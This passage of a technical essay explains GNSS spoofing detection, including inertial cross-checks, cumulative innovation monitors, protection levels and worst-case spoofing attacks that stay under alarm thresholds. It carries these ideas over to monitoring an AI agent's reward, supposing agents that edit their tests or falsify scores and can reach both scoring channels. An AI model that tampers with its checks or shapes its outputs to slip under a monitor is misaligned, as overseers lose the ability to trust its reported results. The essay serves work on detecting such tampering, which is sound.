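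One way to keep the reference separate is to compare accelerations instead of positions. Inside GNSS (2018) describes a detector that does this with commercial inertial sensors and no coupling between the two systems, so engineers could add it to existing receivers. The detector doesn't calculate position from the accelerometer's readings, so the accelerometer's errors don't accumulate into a large drift. But a constant position offset adds no acceleration once it is in place, and neither does a false position that moves away from the true one at constant velocity, so the detector has to catch these attacks as they begin.

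### How far back to add up

The first such monitor came from aviation. Khanafseh and colleagues published it in 2014 in *GPS Spoofing Detection Using RAIM with INS Coupling*. Other engineers had already suggested using extra sensors to expose spoofing, but *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2016) credits the 2014 paper with the first thorough account of how such a detector performs, including its probabilities of false alarm and missed detection. The monitor used the residual test from RAIM but took its redundancy from inertial sensors instead of spare satellites. It fitted satellite and inertial data from a period of time together and tested how much they disagreed, so false signals could fail the test even if they were perfectly consistent with each other. It was weak against attacks that grew slowly along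 a flight path the spoofer knew exactly.

Real aircraft don't follow such a path exactly. In later work, the same group showed that wind gusts help to expose a spoofer who cannot see the aircraft, because the inertial unit senses jolts that are missing from the false signal. The autopilot also helps, because when the false position strays from the planned path, it steers to correct the error, and the inertial unit registers a manoeuvre that the spoofed measurements do not contain.

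The 2017 monitor replaced the batch calculation with the running sum $q_k$, which needs little extra computing because the filter already produces the innovations. But summing from the start of the flight causes other problems, which Quartararo and Langel (2022) tried to solve in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*.

One problem is that nobody knows the error statistics exactly. Suppose the filter assumes a variance 4% too small. With $N$ degrees of freedom, this raises the average of $q$ by about $0.04N$, while the random scatter of $q$ is only $\sqrt{2N}$. The ratio of the two is

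$$\frac{0.04N}{\sqrt{2N}} = 0.04\sqrt{N/2}$$

which is a harmless 0.13 for the 20 comparisons in the example above, but about 1.3 for 250 updates of eight measurements each. In Quartararo and Langel's calculation, also with eight measurements per update, the intended false-alarm probability was one in 10,000. Assuming a variance 4% too small eventually made false alarms a hundred times more frequent than intended. Assuming one 4% too large made them a thousand times rarer, which sounds like an improvement but means that the monitor has become much less sensitive to real attacks.

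The other problem is that, by the time an attack begins, the sum already contains the random scatter of every clean measurement since take-off, which makes a false signal harder to detect. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor would almost certainly detect a false signal that began at the 50th update, but not the same signal if it began at the 200th.

Quartararo and Langel's solution is to run many sums at once, each over a different stretch of recent history. They use 60 sums, covering the last 10 seconds, the last 20 seconds and so on up to ten minutes, plus a test of the latest update alone. An alarm from any of these tests counts. To keep the total false-alarm probability within the limit, they give each of the 61 tests an equal share of that limit. This is cautious, because overlapping sums tend to give false alarms together. In a separate check with 60 tests, the actual false-alarm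 rate was 72% below the permitted rate.

The researchers tested this on a simulated aircraft flying laps at 100 metres per second. After 20 normal minutes, the satellite signals began to give a false height, with an error that grew with the square of time. The researchers allowed a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000 per test, or 0.86 false alarms a day at one test a second. For each monitor, the table shows the highest share of 100 runs that were in alarm at the same moment, with inertial sensors of the quality used in airliners.

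| Height error after ten minutes | Latest update only | Sum since the start | Bank of 61 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| 500 m | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| 750 m | 19% | 48% | 100% |
| 1,000 m | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,250 m | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In the 750-metre attack, the bank of tests reached a detection rate of 99% after 62 seconds, when the false height was only about 8 metres off. Reaching the same rate in the 500-metre attack took 130 seconds, by which time the error was 23 metres. All three monitors nearly always missed the slowest attack, even though its error reached 250 metres by the end. With a cheaper grade of inertial sensor, the attack had to reach 1,500 metres before the bank detected it in every run.

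The filter in these simulations kept accepting satellite data after an alarm. In a separate calculation for attacks of 1,000 and 1,500 metres, the probability of detection rose for about 100 seconds and then fell, because the filter had begun to follow the false height. An operator who waited to see whether the alarm persisted could see it stop while the attack continued. Quartararo and Langel, like Liu and colleagues, suggest recalculating from data saved before the suspect period.

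All of these runs used simulated data that left out reflected signals, atmospheric delays and vibration. Quartararo and Langel say the next step is to test with real hardware.

### Detection on real roads

Road vehicles have cheaper sensors than airliners, and buildings block and reflect the satellite signals. Bumpy roads help detection, though, because they cause movements of a few centimetres that an onboard sensor can measure and a distant spoofer cannot predict. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, 2022) presents a detector based on these movements.

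The detector picks up such small movements in the satellite data by using the phase of the signal's carrier wave. A receiver can measure this phase to within millimetres, but the phase does not show how many whole wavelengths lie between the receiver and the satellite. The detector finds the whole numbers that best fit the inertial prediction and the ordinary pseudoranges, then measures the remaining disagreement. When the car hits a bump, the inertial sensor records a small jolt that also appears in genuine signals. False signals lack this jolt, so the remaining disagreement grows. The detector adds up this disagreement over ten updates, or two seconds.

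The usual chi-square threshold is only approximate here. A disagreement of more than half a wavelength looks like a smaller one, because the system can account for the rest by changing its estimate of the whole number of wavelengths. Reflections from buildings also produce large disagreements far more often than a normal distribution would. Clements and colleagues therefore replaced the theoretical threshold with the largest value they had seen in clean data from a drive around Austin, Texas. They set a higher threshold for streets between tall buildings than for streets with low buildings.

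The researchers created the attacks afterwards by altering the recorded data, since broadcasting false signals in a city is not allowed. They replaced the car's satellite measurements with ones from a fraction of a second earlier or later, corrected for the satellites' own movement. Adding a smooth offset to the recorded position would have made the attack unrealistically hard to detect, because the result would still contain every real bump. The attack began as the car pulled away from a traffic light. After ten seconds, a shift of 0.05 seconds produced an error of half a metre, and a shift of 0.15 seconds an error of about 2 metres.

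The detector caught three such attacks within one second with an industrial-grade sensor and within two seconds with a consumer-grade one. Detection took much longer in the earlier road tests that the paper cites, at 15 seconds for a position drifting at 5 metres per second and three minutes for a system with low-cost sensors. But the one- and two-second results apply to the streets with low buildings. With the threshold for tall buildings, the consumer-grade sensor would have revealed only the most obvious of the three attacks. The detector gave no false alarms, but this was guaranteed because the same clean data had set the thresholds.

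A Virginia Tech thesis, *Accelerometer Aided GNSS Spoofing Detection Using Wavelet Based Time-Frequency Analysis* (2026), also uses real driving data, from three trips in Blacksburg, Virginia. The attack replays genuine satellite signals up to eight seconds late. Standard statistical tests on the difference between satellite and inertial accelerations, including the chi-square test, detected less than 70% of the attack. The delayed signal contains the same braking, turning and speeding up as the live one, but at the wrong times, so the statistics of the difference may hardly change.

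The thesis instead tests whether the two accelerations rise and fall together at each frequency. This test detected the whole attack with no false alarms, but the test drive lasted only 14 minutes, far too short to establish a very low false-alarm rate. The method cannot detect a constant offset or a slowly growing one, both of which the standard tests caught. Each kind of test measures a particular form of disagreement, so a designer who expects several kinds of attack needs more than one kind of test.

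The check is harder still on phones, because their sensors are poor and people move them around a lot. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews an innovation test that other researchers tried on three smartphones. The test reliably detected strong spoofing, but innovations also grew when signals were weak or reflected, and their distribution differed from phone to phone. A threshold that suits one phone model may therefore be wrong for another. Argo and colleagues still class such methods as proofs of concept.

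Adding a third source, positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, has given better results on phones. These positions are rough but do not drift. In *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) fit a smooth path through them that agrees with the velocity and acceleration from the phone's sensors. They then test whether the satellite position is close enough to that path, given the uncertainty of the fit. They used data recorded on Android phones from several makers under real spoofing at Jammertest 2024, a field trial. At a low false-alarm rate, their method detected up to three times as much spoofing as the methods they compared it with. They assumed that the attacker could interrupt the wireless networks but not falsify them.

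Aircraft manufacturers need a monitor that meets a formal standard. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) reports that Honeywell tested one for its AH-2000, a compact navigation unit, in simulated flights at 380 places across the northern hemisphere. Unlike an ordinary chi-square alarm, this monitor can distinguish a single broken satellite from likely spoofing. It leaves out one satellite at a time and checks the innovations of the rest. If every subset still contains an unreasonable value, a single broken satellite cannot be the cause, and spoofing becomes a likely explanation.

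The monitor met the required 99% success rate for sudden position jumps of 0.3 nautical miles (about 550 metres) and for false velocities of around 50 metres per second, which put the position 15 kilometres out after five minutes. For false accelerations, the hardest case in the standard, the success rate was 93%. These limits are much larger than the few metres in Quartararo and Langel's simulations, but the AH-2000 has smaller, less accurate sensors, and a success required keeping the aircraft's position usable as well as raising the alarm. The AH-2000 limits are probably a better guide to what a manufacturer can promise.

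### What the test presupposes

The chi-square threshold depends on a model of motion and on known error statistics. The model comes from the laws of mechanics, so the filter can predict the next measurement closely without information about where the pilot intends to go. The error statistics come from laboratory tests of the sensors and long experience with satellite signals. A 4% error in these statistics can still make the test unreliable when it sums over many measurements, and laboratory figures may not apply near tall buildings.

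A reward sensor has no obvious equivalent of the inertial sensors or the laws of motion. No law limits how fast a genuine score can change. A coding agent may fix one line and go from passing 40% of its tests to passing all of them, and a check that predicted scores from past ones would flag that success as a fault. The check would therefore need a new measurement of the same result each time, such as a separate set of tests.

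For the vaccine trucks, a monitor could use the logged rest periods to predict what the fatigue sensors should show. A formula for how much a given amount of rest lowers the reading would replace $H$, and figures for how much drivers differ and how noisy the sensors are would replace $P$ and $V$. Someone would have to estimate all of these from trips whose logs were known to be true. The errors would also persist from one reading to the next, because a driver who slept badly at the depot would give high readings all day. Treating these errors as independent would cause many false alarms, as the shared inertial error did in the worked example.

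The road tests suggest that an engineer can set the threshold without a theory, by recording how far the two measurements disagree when nobody is tampering. This requires a lot of clean data. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons, an engineer needs about 300,000 independent comparisons without a false alarm. The car in Austin makes five comparisons a second, so it would collect that many in 17 hours, although neighbouring comparisons are not fully independent. A developer who gets one comparison per completed task would have to run 300,000 tasks without tampering. Accepting one false alarm in 100 comparisons would reduce this to about 300 tasks, but someone would then have to investigate each alarm before acting on it.

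Those clean records would also have to resemble the conditions in which the monitor is used. A threshold set using data from streets with low buildings gives false alarms among tall ones, and one set using an older model's honest work might not suit a newer model that attempts harder tasks. Nobody appears to have published error statistics of this kind for a reward sensor, so little evidence would support a false-alarm rate calculated from the chi-square formula.

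## How much error can pass unnoticed

The position can be wrong even when no alarm goes off. In the one-number example above, the alarm went off when the satellite and inertial positions differed by more than 22 metres. A spoofer who shifted the satellite position by exactly 22 metres would go undetected in a single comparison half the time, and a 30-metre shift would still go undetected about 6% of the time. The pilot therefore needs to know how large the error could be without an alarm. Aviation engineers calculate that figure and, in effect, bar use of the system whenever it is too large.

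### The alert limit and the protection level

The calculation starts with the alert limit, the largest error that an operation can safely tolerate. This limit depends on the operation because an error that is harmless over an ocean can be fatal near a runway. LPV-200 is a satellite-guided approach that takes an aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot must see the runway. Its horizontal limit is 40 metres, according to the magazine *Coordinates*. The vertical limit is 35 metres, and the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, which concerns an advanced form of RAIM, requires a warning to the pilot within six seconds.

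Integrity risk, as Nam, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time Updates*, define it, is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no alarm is given:

$$P\big(|\hat x - x| > \text{alert limit and no alarm}\big)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimated position and $x$ the true one. For precision approaches, the permitted risk is one in ten million per 150-second approach. GPS World equates this to one event in 47.5 years, which is how long ten million such approaches would last end to end. A few hundred or a few thousand independent samples are enough to check an error bound that should hold 95% of the time. Nobody can check a bound this strict by observation, so engineers have to derive it from a model of the errors.

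A protection level is an error bound calculated for a fixed permitted risk, so the true error exceeds it undetected only with that small probability. The navigation system continually recalculates it from the current satellite geometry and the sensors' error statistics. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the crew may rely on the position. If it is above, the system counts as unavailable and the crew must use something else, even if the position happens to be accurate to a metre, because they cannot know that it is. Availability is the share of time that the protection level is below the alert limit.

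A lower alarm threshold would shrink the protection level, but it would also cause more false alarms, which are dangerous because they can take away a pilot's guidance in the middle of an approach. The *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1*, a description of the ARAIM algorithm, cites a limit of eight in a million per 15 seconds on the risk of losing guidance, and false alarms are allowed to account for only part of that risk. It also raises the concern that a test designed to catch errors above the 35-metre alert limit might miss large errors below it, even though an error just under the limit is not accurate enough for vertical guidance.

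### Solution separation

Solution separation is one way to calculate a protection level. The system computes its position twice, once from all its measurements and once without the suspect ones, and tests the difference between the results. To check for spoofing, it treats all the satellite signals as suspect, so it computes the second position from inertial data only.

Let $\sigma_{KF}$ be the standard deviation of the error in the combined position and $\sigma_C$ that of the inertial-only position. In the earlier example the two positions came from separate instruments, so their variances added. Here the combined position already contains the inertial data, and the variances subtract:

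$$\sigma_{SS}^2 = \sigma_C^2 - \sigma_{KF}^2$$

where $\sigma_{SS}$ is the expected spread of the gap when nothing is wrong. The reason is that an optimal filter has already used everything the data reveal about its own error. If the gap were correlated with the error in the combined position, subtracting some fraction of the gap would improve that position, and the filter would not have been optimal. The inertial-only error is therefore the sum of two uncorrelated parts, the combined error and the gap, and its variance is the sum of theirs.

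The alarm goes off when the gap exceeds $k_{FA}\sigma_{SS}$, with the multiplier $k_{FA}$ chosen to give the permitted false-alarm rate. As long as there is no alarm, the combined position lies within that distance of the inertial-only position. The inertial-only position in turn lies within $k_{MD}\sigma_C$ of the truth, except with the small probability that sets $k_{MD}$. Adding the two distances gives the protection level:

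$$PL = k_{FA}\,\sigma_{SS} + k_{MD}\,\sigma_C$$

The bound holds for any false signal, whether a sudden jump or a slow drift, because the argument doesn't depend on the signal's size or shape. But it requires an inertial-only solution that began before the attack and has taken no satellite corrections since.

Suppose the combined position has an error with a standard deviation of 6 metres. A false-alarm probability of one in 100,000 gives $k_{FA} = 4.42$, and a missed-detection probability of one in a million gives $k_{MD} = 4.75$.

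| | Inertial-only error of 10 m | Inertial-only error of 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap, $\sigma_{SS}$ | 8.0 m | 19.1 m |
| Alarm threshold, $4.42\,\sigma_{SS}$ | 35.4 m | 84.3 m |
| Margin for inertial error, $4.75\,\sigma_C$ | 47.5 m | 95.0 m |
| Protection level | 83 m | 179 m |

With genuine signals, the position is equally accurate in both columns, and the protection level more than doubles only because the reference is worse. Neither system could be used for an approach with a 40-metre alert limit. Lowering the protection level to 40 metres would require an inertial-only error of about 6.4 metres, hardly more than the error of the combined system.

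Inertial error grows with time, so an inertial-only solution that has run for a long time offers very little protection. A designer can limit $\sigma_C$ by starting a new solution at every satellite update and retiring each one after a fixed period. An attack slow enough to last longer than that period then needs a different test, such as the running sums of innovations described above.

The choice of test also affects the bound. Nam and colleagues simulated a road vehicle with eight GPS satellites in view and assumed the fault was in the inertial unit, so the satellites served as the reference. With an earlier test, which checked the innovation of each satellite measurement separately, the system needed a vertical alert limit of at least 48.3 metres to keep the integrity risk at one in ten million. Combining the innovations into a single disagreement in height reduced this to 28.9 metres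 with the same sensors, which would satisfy the 35-metre limit of LPV-200. The second test did better because it directly measured disagreement in height, which is what the vertical alert limit applies to.

### After the alarm

An aircraft that has detected spoofing can stop using the satellites and navigate by inertial data alone, which engineers call coasting. With no gap left to allow for, the protection level is just the margin for inertial error, but that margin keeps growing.

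If the acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared from the start of this account is one standard deviation, and the position was perfect at the moment of the alarm, then $\sigma_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.001)t^2$ metres $t$ seconds after the alarm. The bound $4.75\,\sigma_C$ exceeds 40 metres after 130 seconds and one nautical mile, a typical alert limit for flight around an airport, after about 15 minutes. The crew would have to abandon a precision approach almost at once but could keep using the position to leave the area.

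In an example flight in *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems*, Honeywell's spoofing monitor caught a jump in the satellite position before it affected the computed position, which then drifted only slightly. When the spoofing stopped, the system detected this, resumed using the satellites and returned close to the true track. Honeywell tested attacks lasting from five minutes to an hour and found that protection was limited in the longer ones. The position computed without satellites eventually becomes unavailable, although the unit can still monitor the satellite signals for spoofing. Recovery also depends on the drift staying small enough for the filter's approximations to hold.

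A sudden jump is easier to handle because the alarm comes before the filter has used any false data. If a slow attack has corrupted the inertial calibration, coasting has to start from a solution saved before the attack, and the error bound has to include all the drift since then.

### Why every bound needs a fault hypothesis

The protection level of 83 metres rests on the assumption that every satellite signal may be false but the inertial unit is sound. A statement of this kind, about which measurements may be wrong and in what way, is a fault hypothesis. Without one, the protection level is infinite. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, set out why, using the standard model

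$$z = Hx + v + f$$

where $z$ is the list of measurements, $x$ the true state, $H$ the matrix that converts a state into measurements, $v$ the noise and $f$ the fault. A self-consistent spoofer produces a fault of the form $f = Hc$, where $c$ is a shift in the state, so that

$$z = H(x + c) + v$$

The estimate shifts by $c$, but the residuals stay the same however large $c$ is. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards depends on the same kind of ambiguity.

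Three sensors that measure one quantity show how the restriction helps. Suppose they are equally noisy and the estimate is their average. A fault in one of them moves the average, but it also makes that sensor disagree with the other two. Engineers call the ratio of these effects the failure-mode slope, which is how far the estimate moves for each unit of disagreement left in the residuals. If up to $s$ of $n$ such sensors may be faulty, the worst slope is

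$$g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-s} - \frac{1}{n}}$$

For three sensors, the slope is 0.41 with one fault and 0.82 with two. With three faults, the denominator of the first fraction is zero, so the slope is infinite. The bound stays finite as long as the sensors assumed to be fault-free could determine the answer by themselves.

RAIM therefore works from a list of fault hypotheses and gives each one a probability. It divides the permitted integrity risk among them and looks for a protection level $PL$ that satisfies

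$$\sum_S P(H_S)\,P\big(\text{error} > PL \text{ and no alarm} \mid H_S\big) \le I$$

where $H_S$ is the hypothesis that the set $S$ of measurements is faulty, with the empty set standing for no fault, and $I$ is the permitted risk. Any combination that is not on the list has to be so improbable that its whole probability fits within $I$. Within each hypothesis, engineers assume the most harmful fault possible. Nam and colleagues explain that real faults are too rare to provide reliable statistics on their size and shape, whereas ordinary noise provides plenty.

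### Protection levels for a neural network

The errors in a neural network's output are not well understood, unlike those of satellites and gyroscopes. But researchers at Stanford and Airbus have applied these methods to a network that helps to land an aircraft, which is probably the closest that protection levels have come to AI.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) added fault detection modelled on RAIM to a system that locates an aircraft from camera images of a runway. A network estimates where each of the runway's four corners is in the image and gives a standard deviation for each estimate. Because the corners' true positions on the ground are known, a computer can fit the aircraft's position and orientation to these estimates. It then calculates where the corners should appear from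 there and compares the results with the network's estimates. The four corners supply eight coordinates and the fit uses six, so the squared residuals, scaled by the stated uncertainties, should follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

Valentin and colleagues advise against relying on the network's standard deviations to decide which images to reject, because a network can be very confident and badly wrong on images unlike those it was trained on. The geometry of the runway provides a check that does not depend on the network's confidence.

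Valentin and colleagues trained the network on a public set of runway images and tested it on 1,261 others. The residuals followed the predicted distribution closely, although the network was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest widening its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. They then imitated an error the network had made, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The resulting residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the method can detect one large error of one kind, but it is little evidence about errors of 20 metres. The researchers also point out that if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can still fit a possible view of the runway, and no residual will reveal the fault.

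Bruvik and colleagues supplied the missing bound a year later. Their protection level for each direction of movement or rotation is

$$PL = g_{\max}\,\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

In the first term, $\bar\lambda$ is the size of disagreement that the test would miss with the permitted probability, and $g_{\max}$, the largest slope over all the fault hypotheses, converts that disagreement into a position error. The second term covers ordinary noise.

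In the simulated case, the camera is 1 kilometre from a runway 3 kilometres long, and each corner coordinate has an error of one pixel. With four corners, the protection level along the direction of flight is over 400 metres. With 30 points marked along the runway edges, it falls below 26 metres. At 2 kilometres with four corners, the level exceeds 700 metres, but it drops below 140 metres if another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, because there are then fewer unknowns to estimate from the image.

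These levels depend on how often the network misplaces a corner, which nobody has measured. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but Bruvik and colleagues had to assume a rate of one in 10,000 for each corner, with faults independent of one another. Four corners can support only single-fault hypotheses, because two sound corners are not enough to fix the position and orientation. The combined probability of all multiple faults therefore has to fit within the permitted risk of one in 100,000. It fits easily at the assumed rate, but if the true rate were above about 1.3 in 1,000, double faults alone would exceed the permitted risk and there would be no valid protection level.

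The test caught the 184-metre error, which was a double fault because it moved both far corners. But the four-corner protection level does not cover double faults in general, so others might go undetected. Using more points along the runway would allow double-fault hypotheses, but all the points come from one network processing one image. Glare or an unfamiliar runway could displace many of them together, so the 30 points cannot be treated as independent measurements, and the 26-metre figure depends on the assumption that they fail separately. Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would first require a bound on the real fault rate and a check of the network's uncertainty estimates.

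### City streets

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, tested satellite-inertial protection levels on recordings of two drives in Hong Kong. They allowed a risk of one in ten million per calculation and set a horizontal alert limit of 15 metres. Every valid protection level on both routes was larger than the true error. The system was available horizontally 87.72% of the time on the more open route but 20.83% among tall buildings, so for most of that drive it gave no position the driver could have relied on.

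Position errors persist for a minute or more, which makes the perfect record weaker evidence than the same number of independent readings would be. The 1,310 valid readings from the open route amount to about 24 independent horizontal samples and 9 vertical ones. Hu and colleagues calculate that their two drives can rule out only failure rates above 7% to 32%, depending on the route and direction, and they describe the result as a consistency check.

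The same drives show how an error model can be wrong without anyone noticing. On the open route, the computed position was on average about 7 metres too far north, probably because the filter treated slowly changing errors in the satellite signals as random noise. Horizontal errors exceeded three of the filter's standard deviations in 79.2% of readings, instead of the expected 0.27%. The protection levels still bounded the error because they included a separate allowance for a steady error of up to 2 metres in each pseudorange. A bound calculated from the filter's uncertainty alone had no margin left, and at one moment the measured error exceeded it by 2 centimetres, which is less than the reference instrument's uncertainty.

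In one trial, Hu and colleagues added 30 metres to one satellite's measured distance and subtracted 30 metres from another's. The disagreement reached 97% of the alarm threshold, so the test missed the fault. The horizontal error was 9.6 metres, within the 14.1-metre protection level, which is meant to bound the error even when a fault goes undetected.

The list of hypotheses covers faults in any one or two satellites, in a whole constellation such as GPS, and in pairs of these. When the list included only satellite faults, the probability of a fault outside it was about 3,000 times the permitted risk, and no protection level was possible. With the full list, that probability fell to around one in 100 billion. But this figure assumes that constellations fail independently. A spoofer who counterfeits all three constellations at once deliberately produces the combination of faults that the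 calculation leaves out as too unlikely.

### What a bound on a reward would require

Nobody appears to have published a protection level for an AI agent's reward. The two closest results, both from machine learning, bound the loss from a bad reward signal without using a second measurement or an alarm.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers an agent trained on a proxy, a measurable reward that stands in for the true one. Suppose the two have a correlation of $r$ over the situations that arise under the agent's original behaviour, called the base policy. Training then changes the behaviour. The paper proves a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

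$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in average reward, each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of reward under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. The formula follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The uncorrelated part averages zero under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ limits how much a change in behaviour can raise that average.

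If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.43 standard deviations when $\chi^2$ is 2. When $\chi^2$ is 10, the true reward may have fallen by up to 0.42 standard deviations. The guarantee weakens as the trained agent moves away from the original agent's behaviour, just as an inertial bound weakens with time since the last good correction. It fails completely for new kinds of tampering. If the original agent never edited its tests and the trained one does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the formula sets no limit on the possible loss.

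The other result makes its fault hypothesis explicit. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that does not seek the highest observed reward but picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, a method called quantilisation. At most $q$ of the states are corrupt. If $N$ states reach the threshold, then at worst $q$ of them are really worth nothing and the others are worth $\delta$, so the agent's average loss per step is in the long run at most

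$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{N}\right)$$

In an environment with 100 states, one of them corrupt, and observed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold is 0.9 and the bound on the loss is 0.19. The reward-maximising agents described earlier can lose nearly 1. But the bound is uninformative once $q$ is as large as $N$, and the designer has to get $q$ from another source.

A protection level for a reward would improve on this by using a reference measurement. It would first need an alert limit in units of the true goal, which for the vaccine trucks might be the number of drivers on the road without proper rest. A limit on the disagreement between the log and the fatigue sensors would not be enough, for the same reason that Nam and colleagues obtained a tighter bound by testing height instead of separate satellite measurements. Setting an alert limit for software is harder,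 because one failed test may concern a misspelt label and the next a payment that goes to the wrong account.

The simplest case is a coding agent with a second set of tests. Suppose a developer grades it on 400 tests, keeps another 400 out of its reach, and treats every test as an independent sample of the situations that users will meet. At a pass rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The two scores come from separate tests, so their variances add and the gap has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With aviation's multipliers, the protection level would be

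$$4.42 \times 3.54 + 4.75 \times 2.5 \approx 27.5 \text{ points}$$

Accepting one false alarm in 100 and one missed detection in 100 would reduce the error that could pass unnoticed to about 15 points, so the true pass rate could still be 45% when the reported rate is 60%. This calculation applies the navigation formula to a made-up case, and nobody has tested it on an agent. Its error model is also optimistic. Real tests overlap, and a shared gap in what they cover would cause a steady error, like the 7-metre offset in Hong Kong, that the calculated spread does not include. Someone would have to measure that error against outcomes in actual use.

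The fault hypothesis would be the hardest part to defend. The 15-point figure allows for the agent having completely falsified the first score, but it holds only if the agent cannot have touched the second. The evidence for that would have to come from access controls. A probability based on independent failures would mean little, because one password may give the agent access to both scores. In the vaccine truck case, the protection level would have been infinite because the agent could reach both channels.

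## Adversaries who stay inside the uncertainty bounds

A protection level limits how large an undetected error can be, but a random fault will rarely come close to that limit. A broken satellite clock drifts at a rate set by the defect, and would stay just under the receiver's detection threshold only by coincidence. A spoofer who knows the threshold can design a false signal that keeps each discrepancy small enough to pass for ordinary error. How much harm the spoofer can do this way depends largely on what they know about the target.

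### Faults and fraud

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 because the cable connecting its GPS unit to the antenna had come off. The unit switched to estimating the position from compass heading and speed through the water. The crew did not notice the change, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off course. Afterwards, manufacturers made the loss of a signal more obvious on the bridge, and a second GPS unit became standard. Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that neither change helps against a spoofer, who causes no loss of signal and deceives both units equally.

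Risk is also calculated differently for attacks than for faults. The integrity risk from a fault includes the probability that the fault occurs, so its rarity lowers the risk. Nobody has a comparable figure for a deliberate attack, so Bhatti and Humphreys set the probability of an attack to one and calculate how often it would succeed. They average the result over all possible start times because the defender does not know when the attack will begin.

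A defender who knew the exact form of an attack could design the most sensitive test for it. But the more a test assumes about the attack, the more vulnerable it is to an attacker who does something else. Bhatti and Humphreys looked for a test and an attack that were each the best response to the other, but found none. They settled for a chi-square test on the innovations, which assumes nothing about the path of the false position.

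### The worst attack on a landing aircraft

Evaluators can avoid guessing the spoofer's plan by calculating the worst one. Tanıl and colleagues did this for the running-sum monitor, whose total $q_k$ grows with each unexpected satellite measurement. They looked for the attack that does the most harm for the least visibility, which they measured with the ratio

$$\rho_k^2 = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_k]\big)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

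Here $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_k]$ is the average error in the estimated altitude after $k$ satellite updates, and $\lambda_k$ is the amount by which the false signal raises the average of $q_k$. This is the square of the failure-mode slope, applied to a series of measurements instead of a single set.

Doubling every offset in the false signal doubles the altitude error and quadruples $\lambda_k$, so the ratio stays the same. It depends only on how the attack spreads its offsets over the satellites and over time. Once evaluators have found the highest ratio, they still have to vary the size of the attack, because a small attack leaves the error below the alert limit and a large one sets off the alarm. In a correctly modelled Kalman filter, the altitude error is statistically independent of the monitor's sum. The integrity risk is therefore a product of two probabilities:

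$$P\big(|\varepsilon_k| > \text{alert limit}\big)\times P\big(q_k < \text{threshold}\big)$$

Tanıl and colleagues applied the method to a simulated Boeing 747 on its final approach, with two satellite updates a second and a vertical alert limit of 10 metres. They gave the spoofer perfect knowledge of the aircraft's position at every moment and of its sensors' error statistics. In the worst 140-second attack, the average altitude error was 9.7 metres, close enough to the limit for random error to push it over. The integrity risk was $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$, or about one in 170,000.

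That is a low chance of success for a spoofer with perfect knowledge, whom the monitor would almost always detect. But it is still about 60 times the one in ten million that aviation permits on a precision approach, so it is too high unless engineers can also factor in how rare attacks are. The risk rises steeply with the length of the attack. It stayed below one in ten million for attacks shorter than 135 seconds but was high for the longest ones, which lasted up to 210 seconds. In a longer attack, the spoofer can make smaller changes at each update, and the filter has more time to absorb the false data into its estimates of the inertial sensors' errors.

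More frequent satellite updates made the defender worse off, because each update is another chance for false data to corrupt the inertial calibration. Tanıl and colleagues expect this effect to level off at higher rates, since the filter gives each satellite measurement less weight when the inertial unit has had less time to drift. They could not confirm this because the computation became too large.

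The autopilot keeps the estimated altitude on the planned glide path, so if the filter overestimates the altitude by 9.7 metres, the aircraft flies 9.7 metres below the path.

The result is very different when the spoofer has to measure the aircraft's position from outside. Tanıl and colleagues assumed a tracking instrument such as a laser, with random errors that are independent from one moment to the next. When the standard deviation of those errors exceeded 4 millimetres, the integrity risk stayed below one in a billion for every length of attack they simulated. The errors enter the false signal as small movements that the inertial unit did not register, and the monitor adds up the resulting disagreements over hundreds of measurements. Tanıl and colleagues consider 4-millimetre accuracy unrealistic for any existing combination of laser, radar and cameras.

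A tracking error of 4 millimetres is large for the simulated receiver, which measured the phase of the satellites' carrier waves with random noise of only 2 millimetres. The noise in its ordinary pseudoranges was 50 centimetres, so a system without carrier-phase measurements is unlikely to get nearly as much protection.

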